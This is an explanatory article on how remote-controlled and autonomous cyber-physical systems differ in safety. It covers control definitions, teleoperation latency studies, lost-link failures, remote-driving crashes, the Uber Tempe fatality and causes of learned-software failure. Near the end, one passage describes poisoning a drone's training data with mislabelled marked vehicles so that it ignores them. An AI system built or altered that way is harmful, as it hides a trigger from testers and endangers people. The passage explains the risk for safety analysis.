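# Remote-controlled and autonomous cyber-physical systems: how their safety differs, and whether self-monitoring can supplement human oversight

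## What separates a remote-controlled system from an autonomous one?

A cyber-physical system, such as a drone, surgical robot, driverless car or insulin pump, combines computers with machinery that acts in the world. A person steers a remote-controlled system from a distance over a communication link, while an autonomous system chooses its own actions as it runs. The difference matters for safety because the two kinds fail in different ways and require different work from the people in charge of them. Many real systems combine remote control and autonomy, so the distinction needs careful definition.

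Remote-controlled and autonomous systems share a loop, which Bellman, Landauer and colleagues describe in *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* as sensing, control and actuation, repeated for as long as the system runs. In a small drone, the camera, satellite receiver and gyroscopes measure where it is, how it is tilted and what lies ahead. A person or a computer then decides whether to climb, turn or hold still. The motors change the speed of the rotors, the drone moves, and the sensors take new measurements. The loop has to keep pace with the outside world. A delay that would only make a word processor slow could make a drone correct for a gust too late and hit the ground.

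Remote-controlled and autonomous systems differ in who makes the control decisions while the machine runs. Under remote control, a person at a distance makes them from moment to moment over a communication link, while in an autonomous system the machine's own computers make them all.

"Control decisions" here means moment-to-moment decisions, not the choice of destination. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard vocabulary for the car industry, makes the same distinction. Its term "dynamic driving task" covers steering, speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not deciding where to go or when. So a passenger who types an address into a robotaxi is not driving it and, by the same reasoning, an operator who clicks a point on a map and leaves the drone to find its way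 there is not flying it.

The words "while the machine runs" are also necessary because people write the software of every autonomous machine beforehand, and if that counted as human control, no machine would be autonomous. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because automated cars follow algorithms and obey their users, and partly because the word does not show whether a car depends on communication with the outside. It also discourages using "control" loosely, since lawyers and engineers mean different things by it. Both words do little harm if it is clear which decisions, and what moment, they refer to.

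### Where the communication link sits

In *Telesystems*, a set of teaching slides on robotics, Murphy (2019) divides a remotely operated system into seven parts. The operator has a display and a control device, such as a joystick. The machine has sensors, effectors (rotors, wheels, an arm), a power supply and its own control device. The seventh part is the communication link between the operator's side and the machine.

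When a pilot flies a drone by hand through its camera, the picture crosses the link to the display, the pilot looks at it and moves the stick, and the command crosses the link again to the rotors. Because the link is part of the control loop, any delay or dropout holds up the decision itself. Murphy notes that the onboard computer may still run an inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable while the pilot decides where it goes.

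An autonomous drone runs its control loop on board. It may well have a link that carries instructions to it ("inspect that bridge") and reports back, but the loop can run without the link.

Designers sometimes have to give a system some autonomy because it is so far from its operators. A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and the Mars rover Curiosity, so nobody on Earth could steer the rover around a rock as it came into view, and it has to avoid hazards itself between commands. Yet Bellman and colleagues describe it as under tight human control, because people set its tasks and it can make only limited kinds of unplanned observations. Regulators have also begun to consider whether control is on board or remote. In June 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed that on-board systems must control the brakes in driverless cars without pedals. According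 to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the proposal would rule out a system that could only send braking signals from outside the car.

*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022), a talk from the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares the control loops of remote-controlled and autonomous systems. The remote-controlled loop has a human operator between the computer's recommendations and the machine, while the autonomous loop has no one in that position. Johnson compared them to ask where self-monitoring fits, and included it in both.

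### Supervisory, traded and shared control

Many systems fall between one that a pilot steers with a joystick and one that runs on its own. The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the best-known account of this middle ground in 1992, calling it supervisory control. In Murphy's paraphrase, one or more people give directives from time to time and continually receive information, while a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The system then has two loops, a fast one that the computer runs and a slow one that runs through the person. An operator who sends a drone from waypoint to waypoint and watches its progress is a supervisor in this sense.

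In Sheridan's sense of the term, the computer makes the control decisions while a person directs and watches. Murphy uses the term more broadly, for everything from flying by camera to full autonomy, because a person is always involved, if only to set the objectives. Murphy is right about that, but the broader sense does not distinguish remote-controlled systems from autonomous ones, so Sheridan's is more useful here.

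People and computers can also divide a single task. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, take their definitions from a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank. A person and a computer trade control when they work on the same task at different times, and share control when they work on it at the same time. A drone pilot who takes off by hand, lets the autopilot fly the cruise and then lands by hand is trading control. If the pilot pushes the stick forward while the onboard computer steers the drone away from a wall, they are sharing it. Murphy adds that in shared control the person usually handles the deliberate part of the task and the machine handles the quick reactions.

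De Winter and colleagues do not count warning systems as shared control, because the person still has to decide and act alone. They also exclude the stabilising computers in some military aircraft, because no pilot could do that job unaided, so the pilot and the computer are never doing the same task. By that reasoning, a pilot still has full remote control of a drone with an inner stabilising loop, because the stabilising decisions were never the pilot's to make.

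### Remote driving and remote assistance

The car industry has needed more precise terms because a person in an office may help a driverless car in trouble, and that help can take very different forms. SAE International distinguishes two of them.

Remote driving is remote control applied to a road vehicle. A person at a distance does part or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating, and has authority to overrule the automation.

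Remote assistance is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot handle. The vehicle's own system still does all the driving. The advice can be quite detailed. In one of SAE International's examples, a car reports that it cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a remote assistant supplies a new path, which the car then drives by itself.

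The British definitions put more weight on emergencies. BSI (2023), the UK's national standards body, counts a person as driving remotely even if they only monitor the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". Its definition of remote assistance excludes any such intervention. BSI also requires the remote driver to be out of sight of the vehicle, whereas SAE International's term includes someone who stands beside a car and parks it by holding down a button on the key fob.

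In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, the researcher Philip Koopman explained that if remote assistants have no safety-critical duties, the vehicle keeps full responsibility for operating safely. Frequent calls for help are then a matter of cost. Koopman saw the danger in a car that should call for help but doesn't, and "is driving confused without realizing it". The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme, wrote the guide the article discusses partly to clear up confusion between remote assistance and remote driving. AVSC (2026) has since added guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants, so the role is becoming a separate occupation.

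Whether a car needs help depends first on its operating domain (SAE International's "operational design domain"), the conditions its designers built the system for, such as place, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may run only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. In practice, the limits of the domain are often unclear. A system that requires visible lane markings may get through a short stretch without them by using its map and following the car ahead, but be unable to continue if the markings stay hidden for longer.

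When a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk is minimal only relative to the circumstances, so the vehicle might park on the shoulder or stop in the lane.

SAE International's levels of automation differ largely in who is responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, but it still works only within its operating domain. Level 5 removes that limit. The revised edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) criticises the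 levels for dealing poorly with collaboration between people and machines, including shared control.

### Three hard cases

A pilot is flying a drone by camera when the link fails. The drone climbs to a preset height, returns to its take-off point and lands. By the test, it became autonomous when the link failed, because no person could make the control decisions any more. The pilot's choice of height and landing point before take-off doesn't change this, because it is the same sort of choice as the address a passenger gives a robotaxi.

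*Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, raises a better objection. It distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which perceive an unstructured environment and make decisions under uncertainty. By this definition, a drone that flies in a straight line to stored coordinates is only automated. One that detects a crane in its way and picks a route around it has a better claim to being called autonomous. The objection is fair. Asking who decides is enough to establish that the flight home is not remote control, but it doesn't establish how well the drone makes decisions. The simpler drone will face the same crane without being able to choose a route around it.

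**A car that stops for remote assistance.** In another example from SAE International, a driverless car detects an object that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. This is remote assistance, and the test gives the same answer, because the car's system chose to stop and will choose its speed and respond to other traffic as it moves off.

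Still, the assistant made one judgement that directly affects safety by overruling the car's system, which had classed the object as an obstacle. If the bag contains a concrete block, the error is the assistant's, and the car may have no other way to catch it. Koopman's point that the vehicle keeps full responsibility describes how the industry assigns duties. It doesn't imply that the vehicle makes every judgement that affects safety.

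If a robotaxi is stuck across a junction and a person in an office steers it to the kerb, that is remote driving, even if the car moves only a few metres. SAE International explicitly states that remote driving is not driving automation. The car does not drop to a lower automation level, because levels describe what the designers intended a feature to do, and the feature is not engaged while the person is driving.

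A passenger could not tell remote driving apart from remote assistance, in which a person in an office draws a path to the kerb on a screen and the car follows it. A practical test is who has to brake if a child steps out. If the person in the office has to, that person is driving. This is true even if the car has automatic emergency braking, because SAE International treats it as a momentary intervention that does not change the driver's role.

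### One machine, several kinds

All of this can happen on one trip. The minute below is invented, but each step in it fits SAE International's definitions.

| Seconds | What happens | Who makes the control decisions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | A robotaxi drives down a street in its operating domain | Onboard system | Autonomous |
| 20–35 | It stops at an obstruction, and a person suggests a way round | Onboard system | Autonomous, with remote assistance |
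| 35–50 | The suggestion fails, and the person backs the car out | Person at a distance | Remote control |
| 50–60 | The car drives on by another street | Onboard system | Autonomous |

Control can also pass between people and the system on longer journeys. Hoem and colleagues describe ships that a remote control centre operates closely in the heavy traffic outside a harbour, and that run on their own system in open water. In July 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, and its computer steered for 2,797 of them. Its crew took over for parts of the trip, such as getting on and off the interstate, so Murphy classes the vehicle as autonomous but not fully autonomous.

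A person and a machine can divide control in more than one way at the same moment. De Winter and colleagues give the example of a driver whose steering wheel applies gentle guiding forces while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. The driver shares control of the steering but has traded control of the speed to the cruise control. With the cruise control off, the driver still shares the steering but controls the speed manually.

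"Remote-controlled" and "autonomous" therefore describe a particular function at a particular time, such as a car's steering during a given ten seconds. "An autonomous car" is convenient shorthand for what the car does most of the time, but it is of little use in working out why the car hit something at a particular moment. Transitions between human and automatic control also need attention. Writing about ships, Hoem and colleagues argue that designers must identify the hazards in every transition and have a fallback procedure ready for each.

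## What goes wrong when a person controls a machine from a distance?

When a person in an office backs a stuck robotaxi out of a street, they see the street a moment late and only through cameras, and they depend on a link that may drop. Any of these can cause a collision that a driver in the seat would have avoided. The remote operator can also drive badly, and an attacker can target the link.

### How far a car travels before a correction arrives

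A latency figure is hard to interpret unless it is labelled as one-way or round-trip. One-way latency is the time a picture takes to reach the operator, or the time a command takes to reach the machine and have its effect. Round-trip latency is the sum of the two, which is how long the machine would take to respond to something in front of it if the operator reacted instantly.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a remotely driven car with a round-trip latency of 0.3 seconds travels an extra 4.2 metres, roughly its own length, before the driver's correction can take effect. This is in addition to the distance it travels while the driver reacts, which a car with a driver in the seat also covers.

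The mobile network accounts for only part of the delay. Computers also have to compress the video, decode it and draw it on a screen. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports a delay of 413 milliseconds (ms) between a steering input and its visible result in a simulator whose video ran on a single workstation, before any network delay was added. It cites American road tests in which a 4G network had an average latency of 82 ms. The car's own steering can also be slow. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a test of remote driving over a 5G network, up to 750 ms passed between a steering command and the car's response. The paper considers the system safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 4.2 metres in 750 ms.

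### Why delay makes steering unstable

Latency lengthens the distance a vehicle travels before it stops, but a driver can allow for this by leaving a longer gap. Steering is harder, because the driver keeps correcting and each correction depends on the result of the last one. If that result is delayed, the driver can steer further before seeing it and overcorrect, much as people turn a shower tap too far when the hot water is slow to arrive.

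The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues developed from experiments with pilots, quantifies this. A car wanders about its lane in a mixture of slow and fast swings. The driver cancels most of the slow swings but can't keep up with the fast ones, and the crossover frequency is the boundary between them. A crossover frequency of 3 radians per second corresponds to one full swing about every two seconds. Near that boundary, according to the model, the person and the vehicle together behave like a simple controller that corrects in proportion to the error, after a delay.

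Even without the delay, the car's position lags a quarter of a swing (90°) behind the error, because a correction takes time to build up into a change of position. If the lag reaches half a swing (180°), a correction meant to pull the car back to the left arrives when the car is already swinging left, and pushes it further. The phase margin is how much lag the loop can still absorb before that happens:

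phase margin = 90° − (crossover frequency × total delay)

The product is in radians, and one radian is about 57.3°. A driver in the car has a delay of perhaps 0.2 seconds from eyes, brain and muscles. At 3 radians per second, this uses up 0.6 radians, or 34°, and leaves a margin of about 56°. A round-trip latency of 0.3 seconds raises the total delay to 0.5 seconds, which uses up 1.5 radians, or 86°, and leaves about 4°. The car would weave for a long time after every disturbance, and another 24 ms of delay would make the weaving grow.

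The remote driver can restore the margin by correcting more gently. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds, the crossover frequency has to fall from 3 to 1.2 radians per second to restore the original 56°. But then the driver can only cancel swings that take five seconds or more, and has to slow down so that bends and obstacles arrive slowly enough to handle.

The model somewhat exaggerates the problem for cars. It describes a person correcting errors that they cannot foresee, but a driver can see a bend coming and start to turn early. The simple formula also leaves out people's ability to learn to anticipate a delay.

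### What the driving experiments found

Many of the latency limits now in circulation are based on a 2019 simulator study described in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023). In it, 28 people drove with an added round-trip latency of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 seconds, split equally between the two directions, on top of 67 ms from the equipment. On a slalom between pylons, the median speed fell from 20.1 km/h with no added latency to 17.9 km/h at 0.3 seconds and 14.9 km/h at 0.6 seconds, and people left their lane significantly more often at 0.6 seconds. The 0.3-second latency made less difference on a faster, winding road. When people parked, at around 4 km/h, no measure of driving changed significantly. The drivers' median rating of their overall workload rose from 4.5 with no added latency to 7.5 at 0.3 seconds and 13 at 0.6 seconds.

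Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms was good enough for trained operators, and called the results "first tendencies". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate investigation of driverless-car companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the study for a danger threshold of 300 ms and compares it with the companies' one-way figures for remote assistance. But the experiment's 300 ms was for the round trip, which is 150 ms each way.

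Newer studies mostly find that people cope with small delays, but the studies are too small to show much about crashes. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, had 29 students drive a simulated city route with pedestrians, traffic lights and overtaking. Raising the total delay from 50 to 150 ms did not significantly change their speed, braking, steering or workload. None crashed at 50 ms, and three crashed at 150 ms. That difference could easily be chance, but an experiment this small could also miss a serious increase in risk. Musicant and colleagues also summarise earlier work on highway driving, in which performance held up at 150 ms but got significantly worse at 250 ms.

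Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested 25 participants at much longer delays. They added 100 or 300 ms to the 413 ms already in the simulator, for a total of roughly 500 or 700 ms. With the longer delay, participants reversed the steering wheel more often, as expected when the phase margin shrinks. The estimated crash rate was 2.3 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6 times, so the data fit anything from a modest fall to a very large rise. Average speed hardly changed, but this isn't very reassuring because even the shorter delay was longer than Neumeier considered acceptable.

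Practice helps people steer despite a delay. Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2026), in *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays*, put 40 people through four weekly sessions in a simulator with 230 ms of steering delay. They fixed the speed at about 30 mph because drivers otherwise slow down to offset a delay. Participants kept closer to the middle of the road as each session went on, and started each new session better than the last. When the experimenters removed the delay, the drivers' average error rose to 0.21 metres above its level before the exposure, because they were still compensating for the delay. An operator used to one vehicle's delay may therefore steer the next vehicle worse for a while.

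Researchers disagree about whether a varying delay is worse than a steady one. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several studies in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. In one experiment that Beech and colleagues discuss, people drove better with a constant 358 ms delay than with a varying delay that averaged 98 ms. But in their own experiment, a delay that jumped between 130 and 330 ms impaired driving no more than a constant 230 ms. Neumeier could not confirm that variation is harmful either, though that comparison used two different roads. Beech and colleagues suggest that the pattern of variation matters. Their delays had a stable average that a driver could learn, while the experiments that found harm used patterns such as mostly short delays with occasional very long ones. If they are right, a network's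 average latency is a poor guide to whether it is fit for remote driving, and its longest delays matter more.

A predictive display is meant to compensate for the delay by drawing the vehicle where it should be by now. Musicant and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a 500 ms delay cut drivers' speed by 30% and increased their deviation from the path by 148%. Compared with driving under the delay alone, the display raised speed by 29% and reduced the deviation by 35%. In their own study, with a 150 ms delay, the display brought no benefit, and drivers braked harder when they turned left across a gap in traffic. The display predicted only the remote car's movement, so it couldn't show where a pedestrian had gone during the delay.

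### Surgery, the Moon and Mars

Surgeons have worked with similar delays. In September 2001 a team led by Jacques Marescaux in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. They worked over a dedicated fibre-optic connection, with a delay of about 155 ms between the surgeon's movement and its appearance on the screen. In a more systematic experiment in 2014, Song Xu and colleagues had 16 medical students dissect tissue and drive needles on a surgical simulator, with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the students took longer, moved the instruments more and made more errors. Every student judged delays of up to 300 ms safe, about two thirds to three quarters accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than a fifth accepted 800 ms or more.

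So surgeons and drivers begin to struggle at similar delays, but surgeons have a remedy that drivers often lack. Operators who face a long delay tend to adopt a strategy called "move and wait", which William Ferrell described in the 1960s from experiments with remote manipulators. The operator makes a small movement, then waits to see the result on the screen before making the next one. Because the operator never corrects from an old picture, the control loop cannot oscillate, however long the delay. This takes longer, but a surgeon can often pause with the instruments still, whereas a car that stops every few metres in traffic is a hazard to everyone behind it.

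Soviet crews on Earth drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon in the early 1970s, although a radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back. They could wait out the delay because nothing else there was moving. Mars is too far away for this, because a signal's round trip can take 48 minutes. At that delay, an operator who waited for a new picture after every movement could make only 30 movements in 24 hours, and would learn that a wheel had begun to slip long after the rover had got stuck. An operator's skill cannot make up for that, which is why Curiosity avoids hazards by itself.

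### When the link degrades or fails

Links usually get worse before they fail. Neumeier measured mobile networks while driving around Germany and found that remote driving was possible in principle, but that the connection fluctuated too much for a driver to rely on it at all times. When capacity falls, the system has to compress the video more, so the operator's picture is blurred as well as delayed. In the experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, drivers with the longer delay kept within 2 km/h of their best-case speed when the video had 2,000 kilobits per second. At 500 kilobits per second, the researchers could no longer establish that drivers stayed within that range. Neumeier proposes a program that recommends a lower speed as latency rises, taking account of braking distance, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the curve of the road.

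When the link fails completely, nobody is controlling the machine, and it has to fall back on whatever response its designers prepared. For a car, this is usually to stop. Vay, which runs a car-sharing service with remote drivers in Las Vegas, has its cars switch to a minimal risk condition if latency passes a set threshold. A stopped car may block a lane, but it is no longer moving with nobody in control.

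An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its lost-link procedure has to be a flight plan. Typically the aircraft climbs to bring its antenna back into view of the ground station. It then follows a stored route, which includes circling, until the pilot regains contact or it reaches a place to land. Air traffic controllers need to know the route in advance because the pilot can't change it at their request while the link is down.

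An accident in Arizona on 25 April 2006 shows how much such a procedure depends on conditions that may not hold. US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, along the Mexican border at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilot's console froze, and the pilot moved control to the neighbouring console, which a colleague had been using to run the camera. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel when the console was used to fly the aircraft, and the camera's iris when it was used to run the camera. The colleague's lever was in the position that would cut off fuel once the pilot switched. The checklist required the pilot to match the two levers before switching, but the pilot didn't, and the engine stopped.

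The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and shut down the ground transmitter to make the aircraft begin its lost-link procedure. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone restored contact, but without engine power it could only glide. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, which made the loss of contact permanent, and crashed near the town of Nogales without hurting anyone. The lost-link procedure was designed for an aircraft that had lost contact but otherwise still worked.

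### Operator, equipment or link?

The NTSB listed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist first among the causes, but it also cited repeated console lockups that nobody had fixed. Someone therefore has to decide how to classify such an accident, and that decision greatly affects the statistics on remotely piloted aircraft.

In a 2003 reliability study, the US Department of Defense sorted the failures of its unmanned aircraft by source. More than half came from engines and flight controls, about a sixth from operators and ground crew, and a little over a tenth from communications. Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) examined 221 American military accidents over ten years and found human causes in about 60% of them. The two results are compatible because the Department of Defense gave each failure one source, while Tvaryanas and colleagues counted every accident in which human factors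 played a part, even if equipment had also failed. Nogales would count as a human-factors accident in their analysis regardless of how much the consoles contributed.

The share of accidents involving human factors also depends on the type of aircraft. Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration found in 2004 that it ranged from 21% to 68% across military models, and that mechanical or electrical failure was the more common cause for most models. He wrote that designers could have anticipated many of the accidents by examining the controls and procedures. A lever with two meanings is a good example of a problem that such an examination could reveal.

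These figures come from aircraft of the 1990s and early 2000s, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's drones. In the 2003 study, however, lost links caused fewer failures than either machinery or people. This may be partly because designers expect links to fail and prepare for it.

### Seeing the road through a screen

An operator's situation awareness is their grasp of what is around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. A remote operator lacks some of the sensations that help a driver in the vehicle build this awareness, such as the push of the seat under acceleration. Distances are also harder to judge from a flat picture, and the operator can't see anything the cameras miss.

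Vay uses extra equipment to make up for some of this. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes a workstation with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, and headphones that play street noise from microphones on the car. Lines on the screen mark the car's predicted path and an extra metre of clearance on each side, and indicators display the forces the driver cannot feel.

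Braking was still difficult. Of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 named it as a challenge, and one had trouble "figuring out the braking pressure" for a smooth stop. With experience, one driver learned to lift off the accelerator several metres before it seemed necessary, and others learned to use the lines on the screen to judge where the car would stop.

Hans and Adamy also have the best field data on operator error in remote driving. They followed 25 trainees who drove 14,292 km on public roads in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024, each with a safety driver in the car. The safety drivers intervened 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, about once every 78 km. Late braking for signs and late reactions to other road users were prominent among the mistakes of the least experienced trainees. In 104 cases, without the intervention, the car would have committed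 a minor traffic violation or forced someone else to react, though not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car. Interventions became much rarer over a trainee's first 400 km or so, and then their rate levelled off.

The study covered learners driving on dry roads in daylight, with speed limits of up to 35 mph, and it left out interventions due to technical faults. Hans works for Vay. The biggest gap is that nobody recorded how often the same people would have needed help driving an ordinary car. The learning curve is the firmer result, and it suggests that remote driving is a separate skill that an ordinary driving licence doesn't certify. Staying alert while only watching and rarely steering is a different problem.

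### Tesla's five collisions

Remote drivers have also had collisions in commercial service. Tesla's robotaxis normally drive themselves, but the company told Senator Markey's office in March 2026 that its remote staff may take control and drive them at up to 10 mph. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the agency. By NHTSA's September 2026 data release, Tesla had reported five collisions that happened after a remote operator had taken control.

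| Date | Place | Speed | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | 8 mph | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb |
| January 2026 | Austin | 9 mph | A temporary construction barricade |
| May 2026 | Houston | 2 mph | A tree stump |
| August 2026 | Dallas | About 0.4 mph | A parked SUV |
| August 2026 | Austin | About 1 mph | A dumpster |

The speed and location of the January collision come from Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal record. The details of the July and Houston crashes come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), which quotes Tesla's filing on the Houston crash. The details of the two August collisions come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The July collision caused minor injuries to the safety monitor in the car, according to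 *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

Crash reports can be inconsistent about who was driving. The January report lists the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged", but its narrative says that a teleoperator had taken over while the car was stopped. Anyone who sorted the crashes by the engagement field alone would blame that one on the software. In the Houston report, Tesla called the person a "remote assistance operator" but entered the driver type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)", which it had not done before.

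All five cars were within Tesla's speed limit, and each hit a stationary object. During a 0.3-second delay, a car travels about 1.2 metres at 9 mph but only 13 centimetres at 1 mph, so latency is an unlikely explanation for at least the slowest collisions. The operators seem more likely to have misjudged the clearance through the cameras, especially with the stump, which Tesla described as hidden, but the public accounts don't establish the cause. A low speed limit reduces the damage from such a mistake but doesn't help the operator see hidden obstacles.

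Crash reports don't show whether Tesla's remote drivers are bad at their job. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports by definition leave out uneventful interventions. The total number of remote drives matters because five collisions would be alarming in fifty drives but not in fifty thousand. Tesla hasn't disclosed that number, so nobody outside the company can compute a collision rate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies it asked refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Even with a rate, comparing remote drivers with the automated system would be unfair to the drivers, who take over only after the car has become stuck in a dead end or a narrow alley.

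Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, avoids the problem by not letting its remote staff drive. It told Markey in February 2026 that it had never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets staff move a stuck car forward at 2 mph, but so far they have used it only in training.

### Jamming and takeover

An attacker can block a control link or try to use it. Jamming blocks the link by drowning the signal in radio noise, and the machine responds as it would to an ordinary dropout, by starting its lost-link procedure. But the attacker chooses the moment and may jam other signals too. If satellite navigation is also jammed, a drone that relies on it to fly home after losing its pilot may not be able to return. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats both the normal control and the fallback, and it can affect every drone in the area at once. Both sides in the war in Ukraine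 have responded by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag.

Takeover is rarer and potentially worse, because the machine keeps working but follows the wrong person's commands. Remotely controlled machines are inherently vulnerable to it because they have to accept steering and braking commands from outside. Encrypting the commands and checking the sender's identity make takeover much harder. Limits that the machine itself enforces can also restrict what an intruder can do. If a car's own computers refuse any remote command to exceed 10 mph, they refuse it from an intruder as well as from a careless employee, as long as the intruder cannot change the limit.

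An autonomous car that uses a link for advice or software updates is also open to attack, but jamming the link can't stop the car from braking as long as on-board systems control the brakes. NHTSA's proposed braking rule would require this on-board control in cars without pedals.

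## What goes wrong when the machine decides for itself?

An autonomous car can brake without waiting for video to reach a remote driver, so network latency and dropouts affect it much less than they affect a remotely driven car. But no human is watching the video, so if the software misclassifies a person as a plastic bag, the car acts on the error.

### Seeing, predicting and choosing

A driverless car's software works roughly in stages. It identifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will go and plans a path that avoids them. An error at one stage passes to the next.

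Misperception is an error at the first stage. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and disregarded the back half, so the robotaxi drove into the back.

A car can also leave its operating domain without detecting it. Another robotaxi drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. Learned software is especially prone to this because it may have no way to represent a feature that was missing from its training. Koopman and Widen point out that if the training pictures contain too few people in yellow clothes, the software may not recognise that a person in yellow is a construction worker directing traffic, or that a person is there at all.

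A wrong prediction does most damage when the software treats it as certain, because the planning stage then does not slow the vehicle as a precaution. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) summarises the investigators' findings. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and after each change it could no longer use the record of her earlier movement. It also could not assign a destination to an "other" object or to a pedestrian outside a crossing. As a result, 1.5 seconds before the impact it treated her as stationary and altered the car's path only slightly.

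In the same crash, the software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a rule then delayed any emergency action by one second to check for a false alarm. The rule would usually have prevented needless hard braking, but that night the car covered about 17 metres during the delay. The safety operator in the driver's seat was looking away and braked only after the impact.

### Where the errors come from

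Johnson lists root causes for failures of learned components, which are software that gets its behaviour from training on examples. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021), a paper on certifying naval weapons, reproduces a version of the list with 31 causes in groups. Six of the groups are training data, validation, algorithm, operational data, complexity and attack, and the rest concern the operator.

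Training data can be biased, incomplete or wrong. In Nagy and Miller's example, a weapon navigates by recognising a turning point on the ground, but someone has labelled the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres. The weapon therefore underestimates the ground's elevation by about 3,400 feet and may well fly into the terrain.

Validation should catch such errors before the system goes into use. Uber allowed new software onto public roads without requiring it to pass a defined set of track tests. Macrae notes that the company's test drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers, yet the software still could not assign them a destination.

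The algorithm may also be unsuited to the task, even with good data. It may be too simple to capture the pattern, fit the training examples so closely that it fails on new ones, or optimize the wrong measure of success. Johnson presents a thesis by Daniel Edwards in which three kinds of algorithm predicted whether a ship with a laser would defeat a swarm of drones. In 34 simulations where the ship shot at the armed drone first, the best algorithm predicted the outcome correctly 33 times and the worst 27 times.

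Data can also become corrupted after the system enters service. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew downloading new data for a weapon already on board. The connection keeps dropping, and the check that should confirm the file is complete also fails. The crew then has a weapon that may malfunction and no way to tell whether it will.

A situation is complex when too much is happening at once or when no option is good. An emergency scene, for example, may have hoses, parked fire engines and people waving traffic away from lanes that look open. Koopman and Widen report that robotaxis have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along the street.

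An attacker can cause errors by slipping false examples into the training data, a danger that Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) mention in *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*. For instance, someone might add pictures of armoured vehicles with a certain painted mark and label them as buses, so that a drone later ignores any vehicle with the mark. Tests that didn't include the mark wouldn't reveal this flaw.

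The list is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how often each cause leads to an accident. Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by the functions of a weapon and get at least 465 combinations to assess. The list also covers learned components better than it covers the ordinary rules around them. For example, engineers deliberately chose Uber's one-second delay, which fits none of the six groups well.

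### The Cruise collision of October 2023

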